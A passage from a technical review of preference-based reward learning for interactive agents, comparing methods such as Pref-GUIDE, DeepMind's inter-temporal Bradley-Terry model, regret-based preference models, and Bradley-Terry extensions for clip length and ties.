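The published algorithm also does not check where one attempt ends and the next begins. An attempt at Find Treasure lasts up to 15 seconds, or about 30 ratings. If every attempt ran to the limit, 30% of windows would include clips from two attempts, and 12% of comparisons would pair clips from different attempts. The evaluator's standard would hardly have changed between the two clips, but the situations could be very different. If one attempt ends beside the treasure and the next starts in an almost black maze, a preference for the first clip trains the reward model to favour being near the treasure, but not to favour the right direction at the start of a maze. Skipping these pairs is simple if the recording marks the start of each attempt.

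### Testing the comparisons against imitation

Ji and Chen tested the method on GUIDE's recorded sessions. Each new agent started from a saved copy of an agent at the end of the live phase, including its memory and the state of the learning algorithm, and continued without the evaluator. Agents trained with Pref-GUIDE Individual and GUIDE had therefore learned from the same evaluator up to that point, and differed afterwards in the reward model. Ji and Chen measured performance every minute in Bowling and every two minutes in the mazes, and averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds.

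They compared Pref-GUIDE Individual with three alternatives:

| Agent | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| DDPG | The game's own reward |
| DDPG with an expert-designed reward | The game's reward and a formula for exploration and distance |
| GUIDE | A network that imitates the evaluator's ratings |

DDPG is the reinforcement learning algorithm GUIDE also uses. Only the maze games had an expert-designed reward. It rewarded the agent for exploring while the treasure or hider was out of sight, and for getting closer once the target was visible. Zhang and colleagues regarded this reward as an upper limit for human feedback, since a formula calculates it without lag or careless mistakes.

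Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 evaluators and for the 15 with the best scores on six cognitive tests. One was the reflex test that GUIDE's evaluators took. In three others, people lined up a ball with a target, predicted where a moving ball would go, or recognised a maze after watching an agent move through it. The last two tested whether people could rotate shapes in their heads and fit them together, and scores on these best predicted how well an evaluator's agents would perform. The evaluators took the tests before training any agents, so their agents' performance didn't affect who was in the top 15.

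With the top 15 evaluators, Pref-GUIDE Individual outperformed GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen show the results as curves without a table of final scores, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. They call the improvement for the top 15 significant but do not report a statistical test. Pref-GUIDE Voting, which combines the reward models of several evaluators, is the only version they claim outperformed the expert-designed reward.

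In Find Treasure, agents did better with comparisons than with ratings for the top 15 evaluators, but slightly worse on average for all 50. They must therefore have done worse with comparisons for the other 35 as a group.

This is probably because imitation does less harm when the ratings are mostly noise. A network that cannot find a pattern in the ratings learns to predict something close to their average for every clip, so its feedback hardly affects the choice between actions, and the agent can still learn from the game's reward. Comparisons turn any accidental difference above 0.1 into a full preference, so the reward model may learn a false pattern and steer the agent with it. Ji and Chen did not test this explanation, and attribute the result more generally to biases and noise from low-quality evaluators.

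### What happens without the window or the tie rule

Ji and Chen also removed each part of the method in turn, using only the top 15 evaluators. Without the window, the computer compared behaviour across the whole session, and without the tie rule, it treated every difference as a preference. Both changes made the agents noticeably worse.

The harm done by removing the window is better evidence of drift than the pairs of similar clips described earlier. Those clips could be as little as 50 seconds apart, and an evaluator who becomes stricter by 1 point in ten minutes shifts by only 0.08 points in that time. The large differences in rating must therefore have come from longer gaps, faster changes or carelessness. If evaluators had been careless but kept a steady standard, removing the window should not have hurt, because comparisons over long gaps would have been no less accurate than comparisons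 within five seconds. Longer gaps might even have made the comparisons more useful, because behaviour varies more over a longer time.

But the experiment does not rule out every other explanation. Clips from distant parts of a session can show situations that are hard to compare, even if the rater's standard stays the same. Ji and Chen do not describe how they chose pairs when there was no window, so the number and variety of comparisons may have changed too.

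Ji and Chen did not try other window lengths or tie thresholds. Five seconds worked better than a whole session, but the best length could be two seconds or thirty. A steady drift of 1 point in ten minutes would shift ratings of clips 30 seconds apart by only 0.05 points, so a longer window is at least plausible. The best settings probably also vary between people. Ji and Chen used the same ones for everyone and suggested estimating personal settings during a warm-up.

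Comparisons across a whole session are less risky if the evaluator can look back. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, asked people to score replays of whole attempts from 0 to 10. For each new attempt, the screen showed the most relevant attempts they had already scored, and they could correct old scores. The computer could then compare any two attempts, so 400 scores would give 79,800 possible pairs.

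With this method, the evaluator corrects the drift, whereas with a window the computer avoids it. In the main tests, though, a program supplied the scores by converting each attempt's true reward to the 0-to-10 scale. The researchers added random errors in some tests, but the program's standard did not drift, so the tests cannot show how well people keep a steady standard with this help. This method would also be difficult to use during a live session, because the evaluator would have to look away from the agent.

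### Comparing frames in a recording

DeepMind researchers had already used comparisons within a single recording to train robots. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to draw a curve showing how close a robot arm was to completing its task, such as placing a green block on a red one. The person moved back and forth through a video of up to 20 seconds and drew the curve underneath, from 0 for no progress to 1 for success. They could stop at any frame, so there was no reaction time to correct for.

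Different people agreed well about which frames in a recording were better, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to rank frames instead of predicting the curve. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another from the same recording, the model had to score the better frame at least 0.1 higher:

loss = max(0, score of worse frame − score of better frame + 0.1)

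If the model scores the better frame at 0.50 and the worse one at 0.45, the loss is 0.05. Once the difference reaches 0.1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The Bradley-Terry loss for a full preference never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the difference between the scores.

The resulting agents lifted a green block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60% under normal conditions. Cabi and colleagues tested less varied data and a simpler learning algorithm but did not compare the ranking with direct prediction of the curve. The success rates therefore show that a robot can learn from rankings within a recording, but not how much the ranking contributed. They warned that the method suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments. Walking is harder because the same position recurs with every stride and no single frame is closer to the goal.

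Their model also had to score frames that the person had marked as successful above 0.9, and all others below 0.7. This set the level of the scores, which comparisons alone cannot do.

The overall level of the scores matters when an agent can end an attempt early. In Find Treasure, the agent loses 1 point per step and GUIDE adds a rating of at most 1, so no step before the treasure can earn more than zero. A reward model trained on comparisons can fit the labels equally well whether it scores typical clips at 0 or 2. If a score of 2 is added to the game's reward, the agent earns 1 point for every step it stays in the maze. Finding the treasure with 20 steps left would then earn 10 points but give up 20. Ji and Chen do not describe how they set the level, so anyone building a similar system should set it explicitly, for example by shifting the scores to average zero on recorded clips and limiting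 their range.

### Marking progress and mistakes in DeepMind's model

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) avoided the problem by rewarding changes in the score. Its agents moved around a simulated house, following typed, conversational instructions or answering questions about what they saw. The researchers found it hard to compare whole five-minute sessions because each had its own rooms, objects and conversation. Starting two sessions the same way wouldn't have helped much, since they would soon have diverged.

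People instead watched a recording of one session and marked moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. When the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress. Picking up another object or wandering into a different room counted as a mistake. The dataset contained 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions, an average of 14 per session. Most sessions had only one rater.

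A mark becomes a comparison between the time before it and the time after it. The team called this the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. A network estimates a utility U for everything that has happened up to a given time. For two times t₁ and t₂, with t₂ later, the loss depends on the marks between them:

| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only progress | −log σ(U₂ − U₁) | Makes the later utility higher |
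| Only mistakes | −log σ(U₁ − U₂) | Makes the earlier utility higher |
| None | C × (U₂ − U₁)² | Keeps the two utilities close |

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function used in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and C sets how strongly the model favours a constant utility over unmarked stretches. The model excludes pairs of times with both kinds of mark between them.

Suppose a rater marks progress at 10 and 20 seconds and a mistake at 30 seconds. The utility should be higher at 25 seconds than at 5, because the rater marked progress twice in between, and lower at 35 seconds than at 25. It should be about equal at 12 and 18 seconds, because there are no marks between them. The model learns nothing directly from comparing 15 with 35 seconds, because the rater marked both progress and a mistake in between without indicating which was larger.

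The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r = U(next step) − U(this step)

Adding 10 to every utility leaves these rewards unchanged. Without discounting, they add up to the final utility minus the initial one, so an agent cannot get more reward just by taking longer. If it picks up the duck, drops it and picks it up again, the second pickup's reward mostly cancels the loss from dropping it, provided the network assigns about the same utility both times the agent holds the duck.

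These comparisons can span several minutes as long as all the marks in between have the same sign. Pref-GUIDE cannot directly connect clips more than 4.5 seconds apart. It can link them through a longer chain of comparisons, or through the similarity between clips from different parts of the session, but an error anywhere in the chain affects the result. The Interactive Agents Team could use longer spans because their raters only had to decide whether an event helped, without remembering what a number on a scale meant. Raters might still have become stricter about which events to mark, and the loss does not correct for that.

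The team also trained a reward model to predict the marks directly. At every time step, it estimated the probabilities of a progress mark, a mistake mark and no mark, then sampled a reward of 1, −1 or 0 respectively. The rest of the network was the same. Agents trained on this model did better than agents that had only imitated people, but significantly worse than those trained on the inter-temporal comparisons.

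This supports Ji and Chen's choice of comparisons over imitation, though drift may be only a small part of the reason. A network that predicts marks directly has to identify the exact step at which a rater clicked. If the rater marks the lifting of the duck one second late, the network learns to reward whatever the agent was doing when the rater clicked. With comparisons, only pairs that have one of their times within that second get a wrong label. Any pair that starts before the lift and ends after the late mark still has the correct order. Pref-GUIDE lacks this protection because each of its clips has its own rating, so a late rating goes to the wrong clip.

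In live tests, people judged 89% of sessions with the final agents successful, which is about 93% of the rate for human players. This result depended on much more than the comparisons. The agents first learned by imitating people and kept doing so throughout training. The team also trained the reward model to imitate people, and trained it on artificial mistakes made by swapping instructions between sessions or replacing the agent's words.

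The team warned that raters may focus on immediate progress and miss what matters later. If people usually mark moving away from a shelf as a mistake, an agent may not go back for the stool it needs to reach the shelf. The model also weights every mark equally, so putting down the wrong toy can count as much as ruining the task. Comparing behaviour within five seconds may also favour immediate progress, since the benefit of fetching the stool may appear only after the five seconds have passed.

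## Choosing the length of a clip and dividing credit within it

Researchers can set clip length separately from the length of the window within which they compare clips. In Pref-GUIDE, a clip is three frames long and the window covers about five seconds. A short window limits drift, and fewer moments share a single judgment when the clips are short.

A longer clip shows the evaluator what led up to an event and what resulted from it, and makes a slightly late reaction matter less. But a comparison gives one answer for the whole clip, without indicating which moment decided it.

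### How one answer affects every step

Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up the reward model's scores for its steps. If r(t) is the score of step t, a clip of k steps has the total

R = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(k)

and the Bradley-Terry model compares the two clips' totals.

Suppose the evaluator prefers B. The loss for this pair is −log P(B ≻ A), and its derivatives show how training changes the score of each step:

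∂L/∂r(t) = P(A ≻ B) for every step t in A

∂L/∂r(t) = −P(A ≻ B) for every step t in B

The right-hand sides don't depend on t. Training pushes every step in A down equally hard and every step in B up equally hard.

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 25 steps for Atari games. Suppose clip A contains one blunder and 24 blameless steps, clip B contains 25 ordinary steps, and the evaluator prefers B. The blunder receives 4% of the resulting reduction in clip A's score, and the blameless steps receive the other 96%. The reward model could fit the evaluator's answer by scoring the blunder at −1 and every other step in both clips at 0, or by scoring every step in A at −0.04 and every step in B at 0. Both give A a total of −1, so they predict the answer equally well.

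Other comparisons can help the network tell the blunder from the ordinary steps around it. Suppose the evaluator judges 100 such pairs, each with one blunder in the losing clip. Ordinary steps appear 2,400 times in losing clips and 2,500 times in winning ones, so the upward and downward pushes on their scores nearly cancel. The 100 blunders all appear in losing clips. If the network recognises ordinary steps as alike, it will learn to score blunders well below them.

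Comparing clips can't isolate a blunder that always occurs together with something harmless. For example, an agent might slow down before it enters a dead end. If every clip contains both the slowing and the entry, the comparisons determine only the sum of their scores. The reward model may assign the low score to the slowing, and an agent trained on it would learn to enter dead ends without slowing down. Shorter clips with varied starting points help, because some of them will contain the slowing without the entry.

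Adding up scores also ignores the order of events. A clip that starts with a mistake and ends well has the same total as one that starts well and ends with the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their formula assumes the evaluator is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and considered it reasonable to weight earlier and later steps differently.

### What longer clips contribute

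Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned significantly more from each comparison when the clips were longer, but significantly less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest clip in this proportional range, since a shorter one would save little time and a longer one would yield fewer answers per hour.

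Christiano and colleagues settled on clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. The Atari clips were probably too short for Qbert, where the agent trained by people never got past the first level. They suggested that short clips of Qbert might be confusing and hard to judge.

At the other extreme, evaluators can compare whole attempts, as they did in some earlier experiments. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as those experiments in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average.

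In a separate test, the researchers cut the clips to a single step, but only for the robots, because their reward model for Atari needs several frames to score one moment. A program gave 700 answers per task based on the true reward, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. Performance differed greatly between single steps and clips, and they concluded that single steps would need significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips.

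When a program compares the clips, longer clips probably help because they cover more situations, and the answer depends on all of them. Longer clips also produce fewer ties in games where points are rare, since two single moments will usually both score zero. People benefit from the extra context as well, which a program doesn't need.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *LEMUR*. They trained a simulated running robot for two simulated evaluators with conflicting aims, one preferring speed and the other saving energy. Each evaluator gave 300 answers. They tried clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps, with five runs per length. Robots trained with the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps of practice, while those trained with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

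The number of answers was the same for every clip length, but evaluators judged more behaviour when the clips were longer. Each evaluator judged 30,000 steps in total with 50-step clips, compared with 600 with single-step clips. The test shows that longer clips are more useful per answer, which agrees with Christiano and colleagues, but not whether they are the best use of an evaluator's time.

Adikari and colleagues also tried asking about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain, instead of random pairs. This helped slightly, but much less than longer clips did. In a small trial with people, two of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per pair.

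### Clip length when viewing time is fixed

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) worked out what happens when the total number of steps watched is fixed. Their training method, SP3O, adjusts the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that an evaluator judges a clip by the reward in it plus a guess at how well the agent will do afterwards. The guess may be wrong by up to ν.

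Suppose the evaluator watches N steps in total, in clips of L steps each. Assmus and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the policy is will be at most

[1 / (1 − γ)] × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies future reward once for every step of delay.

The first term is the error from seeing too few clips. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total discounted reward, or 100 if γ is 0.99. With N fixed, longer clips mean fewer of them, so the average over them is less reliable. Making clips four times as long doubles this term. A smaller δ makes the guarantee more likely to hold but loosens the bound.

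The second term is the error from the evaluator's guess, which covers only what happens after the clip. A longer clip moves the guess further into the future, so the discount shrinks its effect more. If the clip is one step long, the whole error ν remains.

The table gives the bound for γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and a guess that may be wrong by 10 points:

| Steps per clip | Error from too few clips, N = 1,000,000 | Error from the guess | Total, N = 1,000,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
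|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 19.2 |

Of these lengths, 300 steps works best with the larger amount of viewing time, and 100 steps works best with the smaller. When viewing time is scarce, the evaluator should judge shorter clips.

The formula is unsuitable for calculating an actual clip length. It treats the evaluator's opinion of each clip as a known number, but a comparison shows only which clip the evaluator preferred. It also assumes that people can judge 300 steps as accurately as one, and it doesn't address how to find the step responsible for the judgment.

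The formula helps explain the LEMUR result. Adikari and colleagues fixed the number of pairs, so N grew in proportion to L, and the ratio L/N in the first term stayed constant. When viewing time is limited, the main drawback of longer clips is that people can judge fewer of them, but here the number judged stayed the same.

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated running robot, using clips of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. They averaged each result over 4,000 runs. The best clip length increased with the budget, as the formula predicts.

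The evaluators were again programs, and the budgets required far more answers than people could give. At the standard budget, the 20-step clips made 2,250 pairs for each policy update. With 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, the program gave more than 11 million answers. The researchers also gave the program the actual reward from the rest of the attempt, so it did not have to predict that reward. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but the clip lengths that worked best may not suit human evaluators.

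### Judging results or decisions

The total reward in a clip is called its partial return. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, allowing for some randomness. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people also consider where a clip begins and ends.

In Find Treasure, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for the treasure. Suppose it is six steps from the treasure. In one clip it takes two steps towards it, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that evaluators will prefer each clip half the time, but most people would prefer the one that moves towards the treasure.

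Knox and colleagues proposed judging a clip by its regret, which is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

where V* is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from a given situation. Six steps from the treasure, V* is 10 − 6 = 4. The calculation for the two clips is:

| | Partial return | V* at the end | Regret |
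|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the treasure | −2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 − (−2 + 2) = 4 |

The second clip wastes four steps, two going the wrong way and two coming back. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that the evaluator prefers the first clip.

The partial return and regret models differ most when a clip ends before the consequences appear. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a wall. If the clip stops just before the crash, its partial return is higher than that of a clip in which another car escapes with a scrape, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far. Regret also accounts for the crash that is about to happen. The two models agree if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same situation and continue to the end of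 the attempt.

When luck plays a part, regret compares each action with the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Q*(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. Because this is an expected value, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. The formula also divides credit sensibly within a clip. The other 24 steps have zero regret if each was the best available, so all the regret falls on the blunder. Regret resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used, but it compares an action with the best possible play instead of the agent's usual play.

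V* and Q* are hard to compute because they depend on the reward the researchers are trying to learn, so they change whenever the reward model does. Knox and colleagues approximated them using policies worked out in advance, 70 for their main task. This was practical on a small grid with simple rewards, but a game the agent learns from images would require a much larger and more error-prone calculation.

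### What people's preferences depend on

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people by recruiting workers online and teaching them a delivery game. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, earning 50 points at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Each move loses 1 or 2 points depending on the road, while coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The workers compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on questions about the game or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

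They measured how well each model predicted comparisons it had not seen. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing at random, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. A model with adjustable weights for the start, the reward and the end did best, at 0.55. Setting the weight of the reward to 1 makes it easy to compare with the other two:

| | V* at the start | Partial return | V* at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
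| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the reward in it. They only half corrected for where it began, so a clip that started close to the destination had an advantage the agent hadn't earned. Comparing clips that start in similar situations reduces this bias, because the starting values nearly cancel. Two clips from the same few seconds of one attempt often start similarly, which is another reason to use short windows.

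The researchers also trained reward models on the answers. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to nearly perfect play more often than the partial return model did. With 180 or more, both always led to nearly perfect play, though the regret model usually did slightly better. How credit is divided seems to matter most when comparisons are few. But the game was small, and the workers had learned exactly what everything in it was worth, so the regret model's advantage and the number of comparisons needed may not carry over to a game like Hide and Seek.

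Partial return did this well only because Knox and colleagues had collected extra comparisons to help it. Without them, it led to worse play than moving at random. Some of the extra pairs contained clips of different lengths, which help to set the level of the scores in a way that clips of equal length cannot. If one clip lasts three steps and the other lasts one, adding a constant c to every step's score changes the difference between their totals by 2c. A few pairs of unequal length are therefore useful when an agent can end an attempt early, provided the evaluator understands that the shorter clip ended because the attempt did.

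### What each method assumes about the evaluator

The model in SP3O lies between partial return and regret. In it, the evaluator predicts how the agent will continue at its current skill level, without needing to know the best possible play. Assmus and colleagues argued that this is more realistic, since an evaluator can learn an agent's habits by watching it, but they did not test the idea with people.

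A network can also learn how much each step counts. The clip's score then becomes a weighted sum:

R = w(1) r(1) + w(2) r(2) + … + w(k) r(k)

If the weights are held fixed, the push on each step is proportional to its weight. In the 25-step clip, a weight of 0.52 for the blunder and 0.02 for each other step would direct 52% of the push at the blunder, instead of the 4% it would get with equal weights. Preference Transformer, a 2023 model, learns such weights. Assmus and colleagues suggest it as a way to reduce the number of human answers their method needs, but warn that it could have problems similar to those of a reward model.

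Learned weights contain no information beyond the answers, so if an agent always slows down before a dead end, the network may give the largest weight to the slowing. The weights also give the network more to learn, which is a disadvantage when there are only a few hundred comparisons.

| Method | What the evaluator supposedly does | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Adds up what happens in the clip | The evaluator considers what will happen next |
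| Regret | Recognises the best available action | The evaluator doesn't know the best play |
| SP3O's model | Adds a guess at how this agent will continue | The clip is too short to reveal the agent's habits |
| Learned weights | Bases the judgment mostly on a few moments | There are too few answers to identify those moments |

Researchers can also try to get evaluators to judge clips the way the model assumes they do. Christiano and colleagues told their workers to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation. For a robot arm that had to stay near a target, they told workers to prefer an arm that stayed at a medium distance throughout over one that was close for part of the clip and far away for the rest. Instructions like these encourage people to add up how well the agent does over the whole clip instead of judging its best or last moment.

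Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either results or decisions, and that training and the design of the screen influence which they judge. Someone judging results would rate a lucky escape highly, but someone judging decisions would rate it poorly because a bad decision made the escape necessary. GUIDE's brief instructions left evaluators free to do either. Telling them which to judge takes little effort and should make their ratings easier to interpret.

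### Choosing a length with a pilot

For side-by-side comparisons, a pilot can start with the rule Christiano and colleagues used. The researchers cut recordings into clips of several lengths, show an evaluator about 20 pairs of each length in random order, and time the answers. They should include both skilled and clumsy behaviour and let the evaluator answer "can't tell". These are invented results:

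| Clip length | Median time per answer | Answers in 30 minutes | Behaviour judged in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.0 s | 450 | 450 s |
| 1 s | 4.2 s | 429 | 858 s |
| 2 s | 5.0 s | 360 | 1,440 s |
| 4 s | 9.0 s | 200 | 1,600 s |
| 8 s | 17.0 s | 106 | 1,696 s |

Above two seconds, each extra second of clip adds two seconds to the time an evaluator takes to answer, because there are two clips to watch. Below two seconds, shortening the clips saves hardly any time because the evaluator still has to understand the situation. Two seconds is therefore the length to start with. In the same amount of evaluator time, four-second clips would cover only 11% more behaviour and yield 44% fewer answers. If evaluators often answer "can't tell" at two seconds, the clips are too short, even though the timings favour that length.

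Answer times don't show whether the reward model gives credit to the right steps. To check this, each evaluator can spend half an hour on two-second clips and half an hour on four-second clips, with some starting on the longer clips so that tiredness doesn't favour one length. The researchers then train a reward model on the answers for each length and run both models on new recordings that contain mistakes at known times. A good model's score drops sharply at the mistake. If the score is also low for a second or two of harmless behaviour on either side, the model is penalising too many steps, and shorter clips or more varied starting points may help. If the score barely drops, the evaluator may need more context, or there may be too few answers to train the model well. If there is time to train an agent on each model, the agents' performance is a better test, because a drop that extends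 slightly beyond the mistake may do no harm.

With live ratings, the researchers can test different clip lengths without asking the evaluator for more input. The evaluator has already seen what led up to each moment, so even a very short clip is judged in context. To try a two-second clip, the researchers can average its four half-second ratings. If the random errors are independent, averaging halves their typical size, but it also hides differences between the steps. For example, three ratings of +0.4 and one of −0.8 become +0.1 for all four steps. Five such clips need a ten-second window, which is still short enough for steady drift to be negligible.

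## Handling pairs that are too close to call

However long the clips are, the evaluator will rate some of them almost equally. When two ratings differ by only 0.03, the researchers have four options:

| Option | Effect on the reward model | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Force a preference | It learns to score the clip with the higher rating above the other | Even tiny differences usually point the right way |
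| Label the pair 0.5 | It learns to score both clips alike | The evaluator considers the clips about equally good |
| Discard the pair | None | The ratings don't reveal what the evaluator thinks |
| Treat a tie as a third result | It learns how likely a win, a loss and a tie are | Ties become more common as clips get closer in quality |

### Equal clips and clips that can't be compared

A 0.5 label and a discarded pair both avoid naming a winner, but they train the reward model differently. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference is

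∂L/∂(r(A) − r(B)) = P(A ≻ B) − y

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, so that P(A ≻ B) is 0.73. With a label of 0.5, the derivative is 0.23, and training pulls the two scores together. If the researchers discard the pair, it has no effect on training, and the gap between the scores depends on other comparisons. If the labeller must choose and picks A, training pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27. If the labeller picks B, training pushes them towards the opposite order with a strength of 0.73.

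*Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) mentions picking the winner of a tie at random. On average, this has the same effect as a 0.5 label, since the average of −0.27 and 0.73 is 0.23, but it adds noise to each tied pair.

Christiano and colleagues labelled equal clips 0.5 and dropped pairs that the evaluator couldn't compare. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives incomparable clips the 0.5 label as well, which trains the reward model to score them as equally good.

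Pref-GUIDE keeps ambiguous pairs and labels them 0.5, although Ji and Chen describe it as filtering ambiguous feedback. Their test without the tie rule therefore compared 0.5 labels with forced preferences. They did not test discarding the pairs.

With live ratings, the computer can't distinguish a tie the evaluator intended from one that occurred because they were distracted and left the cursor still. If the agent enters a dead end and escapes while the evaluator looks away, the 0.5 labels train the reward model to score entering and escaping alike. A sensible compromise is to discard ties from stretches when the cursor doesn't move and label the rest 0.5. This also loses some real ties, because an attentive evaluator may leave the cursor still while the agent does equally well throughout.

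### How a threshold changes the errors

Suppose clip A is better than clip B by 0.1 on the rating scale, and each rating again has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 (0.14 for the difference). These are the results for different tie thresholds:

| Tie threshold | Correct preference | Wrong preference | Tie | Share of preferences that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
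| None | 76% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 2% | 74% | 7% |

A threshold of 0.1 removes two-thirds of the wrong preferences and one-third of the correct ones. It removes fewer correct preferences when the clips differ more. If A is better by 0.3, the computer records the correct preference 92% of the time. But if the clips are equally good, it records a preference for one of them 48% of the time, so this threshold is too low for an evaluator whose ratings are this noisy.

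The treatment of ties also affects the difference between the scores. If the evaluator judges many pairs like this one, the difference that best fits the labels is 1.15 with forced preferences, 0.90 with 0.5 labels and 1.85 when the researchers discard the ties. After discarding, correct preferences outnumber wrong ones by more than six to one, so the reward model scores the clips as if they were easy to tell apart. All three options put A ahead, but larger differences give the human feedback more influence relative to the game's own reward.

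### Ties as a third result

Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict ties. Write Δ for the score difference r(A) − r(B) and σ for the logistic function. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − c)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − c)

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains, one option wins only if a noisy difference between the two exceeds a threshold, here c. Davidson's model, from 1970, sets the three probabilities in a fixed ratio, which *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives as

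A wins : B wins : tie = u(A) : u(B) : ν√(u(A) u(B))

where u is the exponential of the score and ν determines how common ties are. With c = 1.10 and ν = 2, equally good clips tie half the time in both models:

| Score difference | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 3 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

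Whether researchers can safely discard ties depends on how they model them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's model works in two stages. The first determines whether the pair ties, and if it doesn't, the second determines the winner using the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At a score difference of 1, the higher-scoring behaviour wins 73% of the pairs that don't tie, the same as it would without ties. Discarding ties therefore wastes data but doesn't distort the scores. In the Rao-Kupper model, the higher-scoring behaviour wins 81% of the pairs that don't tie at the same score difference, so a reward model trained only on those pairs would exaggerate the difference.

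Pref-GUIDE's ties come from a threshold on a noisy difference, so the Rao-Kupper model describes them better than Davidson's does. At a score difference of 1, a recorded tie pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.37 in the Rao-Kupper model and 0.12 in Davidson's, compared with 0.23 for a 0.5 label. Researchers could switch to either model by changing only the loss, but they would have to estimate c or ν. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that the right value depends on the application. It would probably also differ between evaluators.

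A model designed for ties doesn't always fit better than a simpler rule. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with three such rules: count a tie as a win for both sides, count it as half a win for each, or ignore it. Unexpectedly, Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than all three. The comparison may have been unfair, because Davidson's model had to predict the ties, while the simpler rules turned them into wins or removed them. It was also about ranking algorithms rather than human ratings.

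### B-Pref's simulated teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how different kinds of imperfect answer affect learning. They used programs as evaluators, which they called teachers. A perfect teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and five others each departed from it in one way:

| Teacher | How it answered | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it erred mostly on close pairs | Often poor results |
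| Short-sighted | Gave each step 10% less weight than the step after it | The paper draws no conclusion |
| Mistaken | Gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the pair | Often poor results |
| Skipping | Refused to answer if both clips had a low reward | Better than the perfect teacher on a hard task |
| Tie-giving | Answered 0.5 if the rewards were close | Better than the perfect teacher on a hard task |

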